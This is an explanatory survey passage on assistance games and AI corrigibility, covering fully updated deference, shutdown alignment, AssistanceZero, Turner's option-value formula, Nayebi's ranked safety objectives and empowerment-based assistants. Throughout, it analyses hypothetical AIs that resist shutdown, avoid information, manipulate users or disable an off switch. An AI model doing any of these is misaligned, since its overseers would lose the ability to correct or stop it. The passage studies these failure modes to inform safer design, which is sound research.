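Suppose the AI would score 100 by pursuing the right function, 0 by pursuing the wrong one and 50 by dividing its efforts. Humans acting alone would score 70. If the AI can't learn any more, it prefers shutdown, because 70 is better than 50. If it can find out which function is right, it expects 100. Even if it would identify the right one only 80 per cent of the time, it expects 80, which is still better than 70, so it has a reason to stay on.

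The last step only requires the AI to see that it will prefer to act for itself, whichever function turns out to be right.

Making the AI believe it can learn nothing more from watching people would block the argument, but according to Arbital it would also remove the AI's reason to defer. Shutdown is attractive to the AI only if humans would act differently depending on which function is right, and in that case the AI can learn which one is right by watching them. If humans would do the same thing either way, and it works fairly well under both functions, a more capable AI can probably find something that works even better under both. If nothing could ever resolve the uncertainty, the AI would average over the possible functions, as an AI does in deployment, and behave as though it had a fixed goal.

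The designer could also try to make the AI doubt its own conclusions, so that it would treat an attempted shutdown as a sign that its reasoning would go wrong even after it had seen all the evidence. But the attempted shutdown is itself evidence, so the AI would update on it and then trust the updated belief. Arbital suggests that the AI would need some stranger kind of belief about its own flaws, but doesn't give a worked-out proposal.

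The outcome therefore depends on what the AI would want after seeing all the evidence it could reasonably get. If it would want what people want, there is little need to correct it. Arbital argues that if it would want something else, a capable AI will resist shutdown much as if its designers had given it the wrong goal from the start. It will also resist changes to its learning rules, because new rules would lead it to a different goal.

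Some differences would not cause a conflict. The AI's best plan might be the best one for people too, or good enough that nobody objected. The AI might also have a narrow task with no use for extra resources, or expect to lose more by fighting than by giving way.

### Whether the belief ends up in the right place

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to switch it off and point out that it still doesn't know which colour they like. It asks them. They say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain about the colour and learned the right answer, but no answer would have led it to give up on paperclips.

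The blog also published an exchange in which Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed the argument. Russell replied that "do nothing, keep observing" is just another action the AI can propose. By the off-switch theorem, the AI should announce that action too and let the human decide, unless it is already sure what the human will say.

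Russell is right if the AI believes that the human is perfectly rational. In the numerical example, a rational human who knew that the AI would go on to earn 100 wouldn't switch it off to get 70. If the human did reach for the switch, the AI would have to conclude that it was wrong about the 100. The AI would resist only if it believed that the human was making a mistake. It might think so because people make mistakes, or because its own beliefs leave out the real reason they want it to stop.

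Russell therefore sees the paperclip example as a problem with the prior. The AI could be certain that people want paperclips only if somebody had given every other goal a probability of zero. He adds that a prior could exclude people's exact utility function and still lead to very good results. If it included one whose pursuit would give people 99.9 per cent of what was possible, they would probably still be far better off than they would be through their own efforts.

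Yudkowsky answered that the AI can stop learning while it is still uncertain, once further evidence is no longer worth getting. It can see that point coming and protect itself beforehand. He expects that, under any learning rule anyone now knows how to write down, the average of the AI's remaining beliefs would be far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to correct, but he says that is a different problem from making an AI accept correction. If the designers got one line of the rule wrong, the AI wouldn't let them fix it.

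Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two sides disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Other defenders of reward uncertainty similarly argue that if the true utility function is among the candidates and the AI learns well, then an AI that refuses to shut down is right to refuse, by people's own standards. A wrong refusal would be a mistake, and more capable AIs should make fewer mistakes. On this view, fully updated deference is a weak objection to reward uncertainty because the failure comes from the prior.

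Greater capability can correct an AI's mistakes about facts, but not its prior or its model of the human, because those determine what it counts as a mistake. Including the true utility function among the AI's candidates isn't enough either. If the AI can't tell a person who wants staples from one who wants paperclips but always chooses badly, it may never settle on the right function. And if Spizzirri is right that people have no true utility function, there is no right answer to find.

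Russell's 99.9 per cent also refers to results, not to how closely the two functions agree. In the traffic and three-output examples, the functions agreed closely in ordinary situations, but the results were still bad. A designer who knew that pursuing the learned reward would give people 99.9 per cent of what was possible would already have solved most of the problem.

On a more moderate view, the objection holds in the long run but may not matter yet. Reward uncertainty can't make up for a learning method that would give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. But AIs may be a long way from having learned all they can, and researchers may develop better models of human behaviour before they get there. Until then, an AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask. This seems right for an assistant that is still confused about its user's preferences, but it is less reassuring for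 a very capable AI, which would learn faster and could also predict further ahead.

### AIs that avoid learning

Both sides of that exchange assume that the AI wants to learn, which Neth also questions. The usual justification for this assumption is I. J. Good's 1967 theorem, which shows that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

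Designers might instead prefer an AI that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as the cautious robot did in the lava experiments, or one that uses ranges of probabilities when it has too little evidence for exact ones. Neth points out that AIs of both kinds sometimes prefer to avoid free information. An AI that focuses on the worst case, for example, may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. So making an AI cautious because its learned reward may be wrong could weaken its reason to consult people about that reward.

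Exact updating also takes too much computation for most realistic problems, so a practical AI will only approximate it. An AI that knows this might reasonably expect to misuse some of what it learns. Neth argues that any such doubt, however small, can make it rational to refuse information in some situations.

The result doesn't show how common those situations are, and an AI could still defer nearly all the time. Neth replies that a single refusal could be catastrophic if the action were irreversible, and that misleading signals are common enough in everyday life that refusals may not be rare. He also thinks the theory replaces the original problem with a similar one. Designers were supposed to make the AI uncertain about the reward function because they couldn't write down the right one. But if people can make mistakes, whether the AI defers depends on its prior, and the right prior may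 be just as hard to write down.

### When an assistance-game AI does shut down

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out conditions under which the AI will shut down when it should. They call an AI "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever the human, given what they can see, would be better off if it did. They prove that an AI in an assistance game has this property if four conditions hold:

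- It has learned the human's values from what it has observed.
- It can reliably bring about its own shutdown.
- The human never asks it to shut down when continuing would be better.
- It knows everything the human knows when making the request.

The first of these conditions requires certainty. An AI that meets all four shuts down because it knows this is best, and the human's order only confirms it. This is the good version of a fully updated AI, but the same condition would be dangerous if the AI were sure of the wrong values.

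An AI can shut down at the right time without doing what the human says. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of the instruction. It shuts down when it should, so it is shutdown aligned, but the user has no control over it. If the user came to care mainly about being obeyed, they would be better off with the chatbot switched off.

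They define a stricter property, "shutdown instructability", for an AI that leaves the human in control. The AI has to shut down whenever the human asks. It has to make sure the human is in a position to ask whenever shutdown is needed, which rules out deceiving or threatening them. It also has to be safe to switch off, so it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

Uncertainty helps connect the two properties. Suppose a shutdown-aligned AI controls its own shutdown, is safe to switch off and doesn't shut down every time. Suppose also that whenever the human asks it to stop, or should ask, it still thinks stopping might be better. Carey and Everitt prove that this AI will obey the shutdown requests it receives and leave the human able to make them when needed. Neither the AI in the slip example nor Carey's faulty AI meets the uncertainty condition, because both have ruled out every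 reason the human could have for stopping them.

Another example shows what can go wrong when an AI trusts its model of a person too much. A person wants one of three things, and the AI has to provide the right one. The AI can manipulate the person into always naming the next option on the list instead of the one they want. If the AI is confident that this works, its best policy is to manipulate the person and then correct for the distortion, which earns an average reward of more than ⅔. But if the person can't be manipulated and answers honestly, the AI "corrects" a true answer into a false one and earns −⅔, when shutting down would have earned 0. Leaving the person alone and doing what they asked would earn ⅔ in both cases, and the AI wouldn't need to know which kind of person it was dealing with.

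## Designs that leave room for correction after learning

An AI that has learned all it expects to learn gains nothing by consulting people again. One design lets the AI keep learning while it acts, so the human never hands over control permanently. Others make the AI hold back until it knows the reward, give it a separate reason to defer, or do without a learned reward.

### One policy that learns and acts

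In reward learning, one part of a system estimates what the human wants and another acts on the estimate. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) shows that this is the special case of an assistance game in which all communication happens before the AI acts. Without that restriction, a single policy chooses every action, including questions, and can plan for what the human may tell it later.

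One example is a robot making a pie. Every pie needs the same dough, but the filling can be apple, blueberry or cherry. The robot doesn't know which filling the human wants, and she is out of the room. The sensible plan is to make the dough now and ask about the filling when she comes back. A robot that has to finish learning before it starts cooking can't do this.

Suppose the right pie is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and each step of delay reduces the reward by 5 per cent. Making the dough takes three steps, and filling and baking take three more. The human returns after five steps, and asking her takes one step.

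| Plan | Pie ready at step | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling and bake at once | 6 | 0.25 |
| Wait, ask, then start cooking | 12 | 0.54 |
| Make the dough, ask, then finish | 9 | 0.63 |

The robot can also save a question until it matters. In another version, it knows that she wants apple pie but not whether she minds worms in her compost, and it may find worms in the apples. If one batch in five has worms, waiting to ask until it finds them means interrupting her for one batch in five instead of every batch. With dozens of possible surprises, asking about all of them in advance becomes impractical. The robot that came across an unexpected vase could also have asked about it on the spot if someone had been there to answer.

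The human's ordinary actions also remain evidence of what she wants throughout. If she starts mixing cake batter, the robot learns something about her dessert preferences without asking a question. The state of the house, such as the untrodden carpet, is evidence too, but only if the robot knows some physics. Shah explained on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL that a robot can infer that people want a vase intact only if it knows that vases break easily and are hard to repair.

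Merging the phases doesn't solve the problem of fully updated deference, because an AI following the single policy still stops asking questions once no answer would change its plan. The AI also has to plan for everything the human might reveal later, which is why early experiments used few goals.

### A building assistant that accepts corrections

Laidlaw and colleagues developed AssistanceZero to scale up this kind of planning. In their Minecraft-like game, the human can see the design of a house and the assistant can't. Both can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The pair gains a point for each correct change and loses a point for each wrong one. The assistant was tested on houses it had never seen.

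The researchers first tried PPO, a standard method that improves a policy by trial and error. Most of the assistant's early changes were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. With basic PPO, it built none of the house, and after several adjustments it built about 7 per cent. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own changes, which the researchers warn could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the human from building to do more of the work itself.

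AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess and go by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero knows the rules of its game, but an assistant doesn't know which blocks are correct or what the human will do next. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network with four outputs:

- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house
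- the probability of each action the human might take next
- an estimate of future reward
- a recommended action for the assistant.

The search uses the first two to simulate the results of different actions, and the network then learns to recommend the actions the search selected. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. Once trained, it did just as well without the search, so the improvement didn't come from extra computation during play.

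The simulated human also had to be made more like real people, who completed 42 per cent of a house in five minutes. Two models trained only to maximise reward, one of them close to the Boltzmann model, completed at least 96 per cent in that time. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted individual actions much better but completed at most 18 per cent. A model that combined imitation with planning completed 44 per cent, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

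They compared that assistant with two others. One predicted what the human would do next, much like code-completion tools. The other started from the same predictions and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 240 | 2% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
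| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

There was no full comparison with RLHF, because raters would find it hard to judge a single move, such as a step to the left.

Study participants each built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

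The assistant learns during deployment, on a task far larger than the kitchens and grids of earlier work. But correction is fairly easy to accept here, because the assistant gets more reward for building the right house. The game has no off switch, and misplaced blocks are easy to remove. An assistant that does well in this game might still resist being stopped when it is confident and the human seems to be making a mistake.

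Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge from the task description whether the assistant had completed it. Since the conversation would last several turns, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and it would get no reward for fooling the simulated user unless it also fooled the judge. They haven't tested this proposal.

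Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game in which changing preferences keep the AI from settling permanently on one θ. Their guarantee covers reward but not shutdown.

### Keeping options open until the AI knows the reward

Alexander Turner's dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers an assistance game in which the AI starts work before anyone has told it the true reward function. It learns the reward at a later time T. Until then, its best policy maximises

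E[ Σₜ γᵗ R̄(sₜ) ] + γᵀ · E[ V*(s_T; θ) ],

where the sum runs over the steps before T. R̄ is the average of the candidate reward functions, so the first term is what an AI would maximise if it never learned any more. V*(s_T; θ) is the most the AI could earn from its position at time T if the true parameter were θ. The second term averages this over the AI's belief, so it is large when the AI could still do well under many different rewards.

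In the vase example, the weight has a uniform prior between −1 and 1. A robot that will never learn more breaks the vase to save time worth 0.05, but a robot that expects to learn the weight at time T can go round the vase now and break it later if the weight turns out to be positive. That option is worth 0.25γᵀ. With γ = 0.99, it is worth more than 0.05 if the robot will learn the weight within about 160 steps. If the robot doesn't know when it will learn the weight, it spares the vase as long as the chance of learning it at each step is more than about one in 400.

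The cautious robot from inverse reward design would also avoid breaking the vase, but a robot that is waiting for its reward function can come back later for the pot of gold.

Turner's formula also helps to justify an earlier method, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an AI for changing its ability to pursue a set of goals it hasn't been given. Experiments in small gridworlds supported the connection, but they are far from testing whether a capable AI would wait for instructions.

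One weakness is that the second term measures what the AI could achieve, not what the human could. Suppose the robot can collect every battery in the house and lock them away for its own use. Doing so would help the robot with nearly any task it might receive at time T, so the action scores well under the formula even if the human needs a battery now. The AI also has a reason to avoid shutdown, because being switched off before T would reduce the second term to zero. Turner proves elsewhere in the dissertation that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. Attainable utility preservation discourages some of this behaviour by penalising gains in ability as well as losses.

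If the AI receives the wrong reward function at T and treats it as certain, nothing in the formula makes it accept a second correction. If its prior rules out anyone caring about vases, keeping one intact has no option value, so the AI has no reason to avoid breaking it before T.

### Making deference a goal of its own

In these designs, the AI accepts correction because it expects more reward if it does. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that this isn't enough. He starts from five requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015: an AI should shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not try to cause its own shutdown, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise do its task.

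He then describes a class of environments where an AI that maximises one expected reward fails. Shutting down earns 0 from then on, so the AI avoids it whenever continuing is worth more. Another action replaces all future rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any real reward, so the AI takes that action if it can. Some states are disastrous for people but still give the AI positive reward, and it will pass through them to reach something more valuable.

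An ideal assistance-game AI is scored by the human's true θ, which it can't change, so the argument about replacing rewards doesn't apply to it. The argument about shutdown still applies whenever the AI trusts its own estimate of θ more than the human's order.

Nayebi's alternative has five objectives in order of priority:

| Objective | How the AI scores |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
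| Access to the switch | Loses points for changing the chance that the switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, otherwise −1 |
| Caution | Loses points for changing what could be achieved under other goals |
| Task | Ordinary reward, between −B and B |

The AI maximises a weighted sum of these scores. Suppose B is 100, the smallest possible caution penalty is 0.5, and the weights are 5,000, 3,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 1. These values satisfy the conditions of his theorem. If the AI acts without approval, it loses 10,000 points for deference and gains at most 4,000 for truthfulness, 1,000 for caution and 200 for the task, so waiting is better by at least 4,800 points. This calculation doesn't involve the AI's belief about θ, so an AI that is certain the human is wrong still proposes its action and waits.

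In Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game, giving the human more information can make the AI less willing to wait. Nayebi's weights prevent this, so the AI waits no matter what each player knows.

Nayebi presents his result as a reason to separate the objectives, but his AI still maximises a single number and defers because deferring directly increases that number. The one-round game in his theorem also leaves out the action that replaces the AI's rewards, so the theorem doesn't show how the AI would respond to the incentive to replace them, which he uses to argue against simpler designs.

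#### What deference leaves to the human

An AI can be obedient without being helpful. In one of Nayebi's examples, an action loses 2 and shutting down loses 1, but the human approves everything, so the pair loses 2 even though the AI behaves perfectly. To guarantee that people don't end up worse off, Nayebi assumes that the human always stops the AI when stopping has the higher expected value, and that shutting down isn't harmful on average.

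The AI can also influence the human's decision without lying. Once it has satisfied the first four objectives, it chooses the truthful message that leads to the most task reward, given how it expects the human to respond. Nayebi recognises that a true statement can leave out something crucial, and relies on the caution objective to limit the damage. This works only if the goals in the caution objective cover what the AI left out.

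The AI also has to ask for approval before every action, because any unapproved action counts as a failure under the theorem. In the two-phase game, this means deployment never begins. A person who wanted the AI to make 90 staples so that they could do something else would have to stay and approve the work.

#### When the AI learns its objectives

The guarantees become weaker if the AI has to learn how to score its own behaviour. For one round, Nayebi proves that

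probability of failure ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where C is smaller when the weights leave wider margins. With the weights above, C is about 0.0039. If the learned deference score is wrong by just 0.01 somewhere, the weight of 5,000 turns this into a model error of 50, and the bound on failure rises to 78 per cent. The real risk may be far lower, but the theorem can't rule out a failure rate that high. It also uses the largest error in any possible situation, whereas machine learning usually reduces the average error.

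Over several rounds, the AI might accept a penalty now to avoid larger ones later. If the caution penalty can only be 0 or 1, adjusting the weights prevents this only for a discount factor below 1/3. With a discount factor of 0.3, the AI values a reward three steps away at less than 3 per cent of an immediate one. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards for AIs that need to look further ahead. The bound on failure also grows quickly with time. At a discount factor of 0.3, ten rounds multiply the effect of any error by about 73,000.

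His guarantee of benefit over several rounds is weaker still. It requires the AI to earn at least B in every safe situation, but B is already the maximum, so even an AI that met this condition would have no room for error. The requirement is this strict because it allows for the possibility that shutting down at the start is worth as much as B. A version for cases where shutdown is worth little should be easier to satisfy.

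Nayebi also considers what happens if somebody alters the AI. No program can decide, for every AI and environment, whether the AI will ever break the rules, because that program could also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. A randomised check can efficiently test whether the AI breaks them within a limited number of steps. For current language models, he proposes measuring deference by the probability they give to a marker that ends their output, and truthfulness by factual accuracy. These are suggestions for implementation, and the support for the design so far is mathematical.

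### Helping without learning a reward

If a learned reward can be wrong, an assistant might do better to help people do whatever they want. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) propose that an assistant should increase people's empowerment, their ability to control their surroundings. For example, clearing boxes from a corridor helps a person wherever they are going.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers and colleagues, defines empowerment using the mutual information between the human's action now and the state of the world later:

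I(aᴴ; s⁺ | s) = E[ log( P(s⁺ | s, aᴴ) ÷ P(s⁺ | s) ) ].

The ratio compares two predictions of the later state s⁺, one that uses the human's action and one that doesn't. Suppose a person at a junction is equally likely to turn left or right. If boxes block both corridors, the person ends up in the same place either way, and the mutual information is 0. If the assistant clears both corridors, the mutual information rises to 1 bit.

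Du and colleagues' method estimates empowerment from how widely random simulated futures spread out, but this estimate becomes difficult to make in large environments. Myers and colleagues train neural networks to tell real later states from unrelated ones, both with and without the human's action as an input. The assistant earns reward when knowing the action makes the later state easier to recognise.

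They tested this in Overcooked, a game about cooking together, with a program trained to imitate people in the human's place. These are the average rewards in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | New method | Reward inference | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

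The new method did best in all three. But the method that inferred rewards was a weak competitor, since it did no better than random actions in Coordination Ring and much worse in Cramped Room. The results show that an assistant can be useful without estimating a reward, but not how the new method would compare with one that estimated the reward well.

In one example from Coordination Ring, the human put an onion in an empty pot, and the assistant added another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. Following the human's lead was considerate if they had a reason for choosing the empty pot, but if they just wanted soup, filling the second pot would have been faster.

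#### When influence isn't what the person wants

Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward for a Boltzmann-rational human. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world. This is the same uniform prior that caused trouble with the vase, because it makes a state with a broken vase as likely to be the goal as one with an intact vase. The assistant can act without this assumption, but the guarantee that its actions help depends on it.

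The average also hides people who want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options might try to stop them from having the child. Someone who wants to save for a pension or keep a promise could have the same problem. The designer also has to decide whose empowerment counts. Reversing the sign of the objective would produce an assistant that takes control away from its target.

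Delegation is a more basic problem. Empowerment depends on what the human does, so if the human takes no further action, empowerment is zero whatever the AI does. This assistant can help someone make staples, but it has no reason to make 90 staples while that person is away.

Rewarding an assistant for increasing the human's influence doesn't guarantee that it will protect an off switch either. Influence is measured here as mutual information, which can't exceed the uncertainty about what the human will do, so a switch that the human uses 1 per cent of the time contributes at most about 0.08 bits per step. If the assistant expected its continued help to give the human more influence than that, it could gain by disabling the switch. The experiments didn't test this or involve real people. *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an overview of the field, lists a later paper by several of the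 same researchers, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*.

### What each design has to get right

The differences are clearest when the AI has already learned the wrong thing. Suppose again that a slip has convinced it that the human wants staples, when they want paperclips, and the human comes back to object.

| Design | What happens | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and acting together | The AI switches to paperclips if its human model allows for slips, and otherwise carries on | The prior and the human model |
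| Waiting for the reward | Before T, the AI avoids using up materials it may need; after T, it may ignore the objection | The reward it receives, when it arrives, and whose options the AI protects |
| Separate deference | The AI proposes staples and the human stops it | The measures of deference, truth and impact, and the human's judgement |
| Empowerment | The AI makes it easier for the human to produce paperclips | The link between a person's influence and what they want |

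Only Nayebi's AI accepts the human's decision without having to believe that the human might be right. But it doesn't learn anything from being stopped, so the human can switch it off before it makes the staples, restart it, and find it proposing staples again.

An assistance-game learner could supply the task objective, so that the human's objections would change what the AI proposed as well as stop what it did. The learner would still need a model of the human that allowed for the original mistake. If that model were wrong, the human would at least have a chance to notice before the AI made anything.
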